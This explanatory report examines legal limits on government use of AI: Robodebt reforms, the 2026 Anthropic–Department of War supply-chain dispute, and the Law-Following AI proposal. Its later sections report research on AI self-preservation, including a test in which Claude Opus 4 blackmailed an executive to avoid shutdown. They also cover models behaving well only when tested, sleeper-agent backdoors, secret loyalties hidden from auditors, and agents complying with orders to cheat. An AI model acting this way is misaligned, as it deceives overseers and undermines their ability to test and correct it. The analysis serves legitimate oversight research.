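In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The Royal Commission counted 57 because it included an unnumbered proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, such as the one that left out income averaging.

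A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It must publish any decision that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy, and it can make a department attend a hearing. A senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. But a department could still try to avoid an unwelcome ruling by cancelling the debt first, as Human Services did in *Masterton*.

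The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has also carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how departments deal with the Ombudsman. These included attaching relevant legal advice to proposals that go to cabinet and requiring officials to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. Carney judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes.

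Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Royal Commission asked the government to consider one. The commission wanted departments to tell people when they use automation, make the rules available to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek a review. The Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức reported in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* that the government finished consulting the public in January 2025 but, as of November 2026, had not said when it would publish a draft. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain those decisions and offer a review, but the House of Representatives has not yet passed it.

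The government also has not set up the independent body that the Royal Commission suggested to audit automated decisions. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, called for one again in November 2026. It gave the example of software that determines how much home care older Australians receive. The centre found that the tool often underestimates what people need and that the staff who carry out the assessments are not allowed to correct it.

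## Anthropic v. Department of War: who may limit the state's use of AI

Australian officials decided what the Robodebt software would do, but when a government buys AI from a private company, the company may want to set its own limits. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department banned Anthropic from its supply chain under two laws. A court in California struck down one ban, and a court in Washington upheld the other.

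In this dispute, a contract clause restrained the Department, and the supplier could enforce it by withholding its product. A supplier's leverage doesn't depend on government employees, so it could survive the automation of their work. It might even grow as the state came to rely on AI.

### Two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Department had also cleared the company to support top secret projects after vetting it for 18 months.

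Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, an AI system could identify a target, determine that it met the conditions for an attack, and fire without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude could not yet choose targets reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

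### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services. In one heading, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

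Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and the rest of the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

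Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have stopped even a caterer at a naval base from using Claude to plan its menus. Within days the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off access.

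Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### California: punishment for criticism

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 27 August she issued a final judgment in Anthropic's favour on almost every claim.

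Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's only official explanation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. He called Anthropic a growing risk, partly because it had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the Department kept negotiating with Anthropic, and officials later discussed using its newer Mythos model in cyber defence. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

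She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no chance to respond before the penalties took effect and had not shown that it needed to act so quickly.

Finally, she found that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it because it feared attacks on military computer systems through the global technology trade. The law lets the Department exclude a supplier from national security systems, but it does not let the Department make its contractors end unrelated business with that supplier. It also requires the Secretary to determine that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the California court found no record of which milder measures Hegseth had considered.

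None of this obliged the Department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier. She objected to the penalties it had added.

### Washington: training as manipulation

The second ban relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases. Challenges under that section go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military supplies during a conflict.

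The D.C. Circuit then decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the ban, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Much of the difference between the two courts' rulings comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | Section 3252 (California) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
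| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Purpose or effect | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Anthropic not covered | Anthropic covered |

Katsas's argument starts from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. That training shapes the product's design and operation. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, in a definition that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the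 model to refuse something.

Anthropic replied that Congress had been thinking of saboteurs. But according to the National Law Review, the majority held that the law depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why. The conservative news site RedState reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he thought manipulation was a "certainty", and the law required only a risk. He considered Lin's ruling compatible with his own because section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which implies hostility, while the law in his case refers to "any person".

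Section 4713 also requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over checking every military system that used Claude. Anthropic argued that the label would damage its reputation more than an ordinary contract termination. The judges were sceptical, noting that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the ban.

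On due process, the majority held that the Department could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, which the statute allows when there is an urgent national security need. On free speech, it held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The Department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company publicly advocated its views, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's essay.

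That history is good evidence that the refusal caused the break. It doesn't explain as well why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But only the California court had to rule on that order. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower ban that covers the Department's own systems and contractors' work for it.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. Judges often interpret a general term at the end of a list by looking at the terms before it. If a law punished anyone who "burgled, vandalised or otherwise entered" a house, few people would apply it to a dinner guest. In the same way, Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" as meaning something deceptive or subversive, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. She warned that under the majority's reading the government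 could designate any contractor that enforced contract terms it disliked, even if the terms were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

The National Law Review gives examples of what the reading might cover. A software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access to a product, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" the product. The reading might also cover a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, unless the government had asked for that training.

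The majority's definition isn't enough by itself to exclude a supplier, because the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security. But judges tend to defer to the government on that question. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

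### Could Anthropic enforce its limits?

The courts described Anthropic's control over Claude very differently. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Once a model is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off. It can only train a replacement, which the Department tests before use.

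The D.C. Circuit focused more on what Anthropic does before delivery. It said that the restrictions Anthropic encodes in Claude had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

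Both descriptions could be accurate. A supplier can enforce a contract clause by suing or refusing to renew, while training can make a model refuse a request immediately. But the undisputed facts in Lin's ruling don't show whether Claude Gov would have refused either of the disputed uses. The refusals she discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

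This gap matters because if Claude Gov would have done the surveillance when asked, the Department could have broken the contract without Anthropic finding out, much as a studio could pass off a chatbot's outline as an executive's. If it would have refused, deleting the clause would not have given the Department what it wanted. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, assumes that Anthropic would have had to create new models that would do the work. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a Supreme Court case about a website designer, to argue that the Constitution protects the company from being forced to create them.

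The courts also disagreed about the significance of an Anthropic executive's comment to a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState says press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred that use, and said the dispute left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and noted that Amodei had told the Department before the ban that he had no objection.

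The Department's worry about reliability is reasonable even if Anthropic behaved well throughout. A commander can't depend on software that might refuse an order during a battle, and no test can cover every order. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, uncertainty about how a model will behave is a reason to be careful with every AI supplier.

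### Elected officials, suppliers or Congress

The Department's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but the public can't vote out Anthropic's managers. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A different company might set limits for much worse reasons, such as protecting its sales in a hostile country, and an army that bought from ten suppliers might have to check ten sets of rules before acting.

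Michael had some evidence for the charge of a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If drones were approaching a base at night, people could die while the Department waited for someone at Anthropic to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations. Still, a supplier that decides on exceptions one at a time has more influence than one that sets a fixed rule before the sale.

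But the phrase "all lawful uses" restrains the Department only as much as the law does. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons have been in an internal directive, which its leaders can change without asking Congress. American agencies can also buy some personal data, such as location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to study one person's records. A thousand analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, could study a million people a year and would need about 270 years to cover the country's adults. Much of people's current protection comes from this shortage of analysts. AI could end the shortage without anyone breaking the law, and it would leave fewer analysts who might refuse the work or tell a journalist.

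Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons is better justified than its refusal on surveillance. Anthropic knows more than its customers about when Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons resembles an engine maker's warning not to fly above a certain height. Anthropic's warning would no longer apply if later models proved reliable. Its refusal on surveillance rests mainly on a judgment about what the law should forbid. That judgment may be right, but Anthropic has no more authority to make it than anyone else.

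The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants Congress to set the limits, but it has supported Anthropic in court, joining a brief with FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation. A statute would have clear advantages over a contract, because it could bind the Department whichever supplier it used, even when it wrote its own software, and could give people a right to sue. An American whom the Department monitored with Claude would not be a party to Anthropic's contract and probably couldn't enforce it.

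Congress, however, would have to pass such a law over the objections of the people it restrains. The president commands the armed forces and can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Anthropic could put its limits in a contract without an act of Congress. Contracts are therefore a useful stopgap, provided the government can't punish a supplier for insisting on its limits.

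### What rival suppliers accepted

The Department could replace Anthropic, as Mackay Radio replaced its striking operators. OpenAI quickly made a deal with the Pentagon. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would restrict unmanned killing and mass surveillance through its own constraints on use, not through guarantees in the contract. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

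If OpenAI has built those constraints into its software, they would seem to count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reading, perhaps more clearly than Anthropic's contract terms do. The majority's definition can't explain why the Department accepted one company and banned the other. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto, and a company whose contract contains no promise the Department could break may look less like a rival authority.

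Like group B in Weingast's game, OpenAI gained from Anthropic's loss and may be the next target. The suppliers could make a limit binding if they all insisted on it, because the Department could not buy a comparable model elsewhere. But each supplier can win business by dropping the limit first, and an agreement among competitors to keep it might break antitrust law.

OpenAI faced a backlash from customers and employees over the deal. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that the company lost a senior executive, received a protest letter from staff and saw the rate at which people uninstalled its product rise by nearly 300%. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. AI companies still need skilled people, so their staff have some leverage over what the companies sell to the state. Staff would lose much of that leverage if AI took over the work of building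 AI.

Because of the ban, refusing cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That is at least ten times what its agreement with the Department could have brought in. A company worth over $900 billion can absorb that loss, but a start-up that sold mainly to military contractors would probably have to give in.

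MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also thought the ban could deprive the government of access to the best models.

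### What remains open

Neither court decided whether the Department may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or let it choose whom to kill. The cases were about how the government could treat a supplier that refused to take part. They also didn't settle whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, because Hegseth never carried out that threat. If he or a later secretary succeeded in doing so, suppliers would lose even the ability to stop supplying the government.

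For now contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Department. It's less clear whether the restriction covers, for example, a human resources program that runs on Claude and serves the whole company. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. They would be doing voluntarily much of what Hegseth tried to order and Lin ruled unlawful.

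On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (*en banc*). It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. An appeal against Lin's judgment would go instead to the Ninth Circuit, so the Supreme Court may eventually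 have to consider both laws.

Congress has not settled the matter either. A Senate bill covers how large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Such reports could help legislators learn when military AI fails, but they would not determine what the Department may use it for.

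## A proposal to make government AI refuse unlawful orders

Anthropic tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with its software by putting conditions in a contract. Another approach is to build software that refuses illegal orders. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law journal article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes this for *AI agents*, which can carry out tasks on a computer as an employee would. A law-following agent would do what its superiors asked, but only within the law. The aim is to preserve the check on governments that now comes from staff who refuse to break the law.

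### How officials resist

In September 1972, two months before a presidential election, the White House lawyer John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of nearly 500 people who worked for President Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, or had given him money. Dean wanted the agency to investigate them. Walters warned him that this would be disastrous and took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and handed it to congressional staff the following year. Dean's plan failed because he needed the tax agency's cooperation.

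Officials can also resist an order more quietly, by asking for it in writing, sending it to the lawyers, or delaying until the person who gave it loses interest. Or they can tell outsiders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 because insiders spoke up. Such disclosures usually come too late to prevent the abuse, but they can lead to trials and reforms.

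Fear of prosecution also matters, because an official who carries out an illegal order may face charges under a later president. The law protects many officials from dismissal if they refuse such an order.

These checks often fail. A president can pardon people who commit federal crimes for him, and he can replace a reluctant official with a willing one. In Australia, officials kept the Robodebt scheme going for years despite legal warnings. A fair comparison is therefore between AI and real officials, who sometimes refuse unlawful orders but often obey them.

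### What an obedient AI workforce removes

Suppose an illegal operation needs 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling someone outside. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 20 copies of the same AI model do the work instead, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance falls to about 10%. If the model's developer has trained it to obey, the chance is close to zero.

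The 88% figure is too high because real officials don't decide independently. They watch one another, and their superiors can pick loyal people. But a leader who needs many people still has to worry about the least cooperative of them.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect the government's AI systems to put obedience first unless the law requires otherwise. Such systems would have no career to protect and no fear of prison. They also wouldn't talk to journalists, because their designers would have to make them keep government secrets.

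AI could weaken outside checks as well. If agents can cancel thousands of people's benefits in an hour, a judge may not hear about it in time to stop them. And if an agent breaks into a rival politician's computer, the victim may never discover that the agent worked for the government.

### How much AI the US government uses

In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published the government's latest inventory of AI uses. It lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial. Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning they can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security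 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

The inventory is a poor guide to how much work AI does. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, where an unlawful order could do the most harm. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report ordinary commercial products together instead of listing each use. The total rose by 70% or 105% in a year, depending on which 2024 count one uses. Part of the increase comes from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it changed what it reported, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

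The high-impact figure may also be too low. A use counts as high-impact only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, and agencies excluded 110 uses that they would otherwise have presumed high-impact. An official who approves whatever the software recommends might say that the software was not the principal basis.

Many entries in the inventory are still plans, and others only help staff with their work. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the inventory as a massive transfer of decisions from people to machines. But some tools already check whether officials are following the president's policies. FedScoop reports that an agency in the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with his orders against diversity programmes.

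In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith interviews the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who imagines a much more powerful version. The White House would train an AI "oracle" on the president's speeches and on his reactions to a sample of its decisions. Officials throughout the government would have to consult it before they acted. Goldsmith, a former government lawyer, doubts that the government could build this within five years.

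### Duties without rights

Law-following agents would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which lets people sue for harm. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest where agents use the state's power over people, for example in surveillance, prosecutions and prisons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) acknowledge in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that an agent that designs leaflets for national parks may not need the requirement.

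Existing law imposes duties on people and organisations, so strictly speaking an AI agent can't break it. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat agents as *legal actors*, which have duties but don't need to have rights. The law already does roughly the reverse for babies, who have rights but hardly any duties. To show why this might make sense for a machine, they imagine a knife that could detect when someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. The people who build and use agents would still be responsible for making sure that the agents follow the law.

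Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, criticises other parts of the proposal but thinks this part is workable. Spanish law already lets courts and regulators sue or fine some investment funds that are not legal persons. An AI agent could likewise have its own pool of money for fines, though a fine might not influence an agent that didn't care about money.

Many crimes depend on what a person intended, and philosophers disagree about whether AI can intend anything. But courts usually infer intention from behaviour, and they could do the same for an AI agent without settling that question.

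Deciding what an agent should do is harder when the law is unclear. If it relied on its own interpretation, it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues see more promise in having it predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since these can help someone escape punishment without making the act legal. But many legal questions that arise inside a government never reach a court, so an agent might sometimes have to ask a human lawyer.

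### Testing agents and correcting their mistakes

Before the government could use an agent in a sensitive job, the agent would need a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the rules that bar people with certain criminal convictions from joining the FBI or the armed forces.

Testing first matters because suing afterwards may not work. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. To punish him for insulting a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue. The law applies to a "person", which the AI is not, the pharmacist was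 deceived, and the state itself may be immune.

Congress could close this gap by letting people sue the federal government when its AI agents break the law, with a similar change for the states. Courts could also cancel decisions by agents that had not passed the test. Both remedies would help people who knew what had happened to them, but someone under secret surveillance would probably never go to court.

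### An order to collect records on a rival

Suppose a White House aide wants to damage a senator who is running against the president. The aide tells an AI agent at the tax agency to collect the senator's tax returns and anything else it can find, and to look for something embarrassing. US law generally keeps tax returns confidential. The president can obtain one by personally signing a written request that gives a reason, but must then report the request to a congressional committee.

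An obedient agent gathers the files in a few minutes. Nobody else at the agency needs to know, and the aide can tell the agent to delete its notes. A tax official who disclosed the returns could go to prison, but that threat doesn't affect the software.

A law-following agent might collect the senator's speeches and voting record, which are public, but it would refuse to hand over the returns without a signed request. The president could still sign one, but his name would then be on the record and Congress should hear about it.

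A human official might also refuse, or she might stall or call a journalist. She might instead hand over the files because she supports the president or fears losing her job. The aide can't be sure which she will do, and every official he asks becomes a possible witness.

If the law-following agent refuses, the aide could try again by calling the project a fraud investigation, which could be a lawful reason to examine much of the same material. He could also divide the work among ten agents so that none sees the whole plan. An experienced investigator might be suspicious of a case that began in the White House a month before an election. An agent would need the same background information to notice the problem, so its designers would have to decide how much it should check before accepting an instruction.

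The aide could also replace the agent. To replace Walters, Nixon would have needed someone both willing to help and able to run the tax agency. Installing a different AI model might take an afternoon. The agent's refusal would restrain the White House only if the law barred untested replacements and someone outside the White House could enforce that ban.

### Who decides what the law means

The president can interpret the law for the executive branch, but usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 an opinion from that office defined torture so narrowly that it allowed brutal interrogations of terrorism suspects. An AI agent that treated the office's opinions as final would have accepted orders to help with those interrogations. Goldsmith withdrew the opinion in 2004, when he ran the office.

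O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest that the office, or the legal effect of its opinions, may need reform. An agent that predicted court rulings could treat an official opinion as evidence of what the law means without being bound by it. The president might object that this took away his constitutional power to interpret the law for his own staff. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments against this objection, but they worry that the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power.

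Giving judges the final say creates a different risk. If one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country, any mistake in it would immediately affect them all. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

A ruling party that controls the legislature could also make an abuse legal. In the 1850s, American law required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and some northern juries refused to convict those who helped them. A law-following agent might have sent the fugitives back. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop, and they don't argue that law should be an agent's only constraint. Their proposal would give more protection against a leader who can't easily change the law, for instance because the constitution forbids what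 he wants and his party lacks the votes to amend it.

### Would the agents really refuse?

Hernandez Delgado argues that nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced AI agent will keep following the law. She particularly worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves well during a test and differently once supervision weakens. In experiments, some models have recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour.

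She also cites experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In one, an AI model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows why an instruction to obey the law may not be enough.

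Those models broke the rules on their own initiative, so the experiment doesn't measure whether AI will obey an illegal order. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested something closer to that in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. They had people instruct either a human or an AI agent to report the result of a die roll, with more money for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the human agents refused, but the AI models usually complied. Adding a specific ban on cheating made the models comply less often, but usually did not stop them completely. A small lie about a die roll is very different from spying on a senator, and there seems to be no widely used test that gives models unlawful government orders. Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark for legal compliance that would also check whether agents behave differently in different settings.

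Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If an agent refused all 1,000 unlawful orders in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent given 10,000 such orders in a year would obey about 30. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

Another difficulty is that an agent can follow the wording of a law and still defeat its purpose. An agent that wasn't allowed to open the senator's tax return might work out most of its contents from other government databases. To recognise the problem, it would have to understand what the confidentiality law is meant to protect. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a guide partly because people disagree less about what the law is. Hernandez Delgado replies that interpreting a law's purpose brings back many of the disagreements about values.

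She recommends monitoring agents after deployment, limiting what they can do, and training them to treat lawful conduct as part of who they are. None of these measures guarantees that agents will obey the law, though governments can't guarantee that of their human staff either. But a flaw in a widely used model could affect every office that uses it at once, while one official's failure affects only the cases that official handles.

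### Hidden loyalties

A model could also pass the tests because someone had trained it to hide its loyalties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. A *secret loyalty* could be even harder to detect, because the model would favour a particular person or organisation whenever it could, without needing a signal such as a date. For example, an agent might search the records of every politician except the president's allies, and each search could be lawful on its own.

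In another experiment, auditors tried to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. They succeeded only when they had its training data and its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Auditors who could only ask the model questions failed. This makes the choice of auditor important. The government bodies now able to check models belong to the executive branch, which would have little reason to look for a loyalty to its own leaders. The executive also decides whether AI companies get government contracts and some of the licences they need.

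The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to assign the audits to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, or to another independent body. The president appoints the GAO's head for 15 years but can't dismiss them. Even so, the auditors would depend on AI companies to provide complete training records, and on the government to run the version they had tested.

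### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic already trains Claude to resist some abuses of power, but the company wrote the rules itself. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure would need, like a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, remain accountable to courts and elections, and are acting openly.

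Claude's constitution relies on legitimacy as well as legality, so Claude might resist a power grab that a captured legislature had approved. But people disagree about legitimacy even more than they disagree about law, and nobody elected Claude or Anthropic to decide what is legitimate. Anthropic can amend the document without anyone else's consent. It also doesn't fully cover some specialised models, so a model built for the government might follow different rules.

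The constitution also asks Claude, at least for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust the model's judgment enough. Claude could therefore refuse the order, as Walters did, but unlike him it would not give the list to Congress.

### When resistance frustrates voters

Officials' resistance isn't always good for democracy. Shortly before leaving office, President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit at his desk saying "Do this, do that" and nothing would happen. In his conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith points out that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. If people vote for a candidate who promises to close a programme, officials who quietly keep it open are overriding the election.

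Law-following AI would address much of that complaint, because it would carry out lawful orders without delay. It might even give a president more control over policy than any president has had. But it would also carry out promptly the lawful but unwise orders that officials now slow down. Rozenshtein gives the example of a model that scores asylum applications, which one president could set to be very strict and the next to be very generous. The agent would accept any setting that the law allowed, so the same application could succeed under one president and fail weeks later under the next.

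Rozenshtein suggests that people imagine this power in the hands of a president they oppose. He also notes that voters elect Congress too, so the president isn't alone in being able to claim to speak for them. Congress could better keep some of the delay by writing it into law, for example by requiring a waiting period before a major change takes effect. Voters would then know about the delay and could ask their representatives to shorten it.

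### Rules and tools for oversight

Because the government needs money from Congress to buy and run AI agents, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund only agents that have passed a law-following test. This would also help suppliers, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic left them at risk if they chose on their own to train their models to refuse tasks. The main weakness is that an agent the government already owns may cost little to run, so a president could keep using it for some time without new money. Chips that run only certified agents might prevent this, if Congress could make sure that the government had no other chips.

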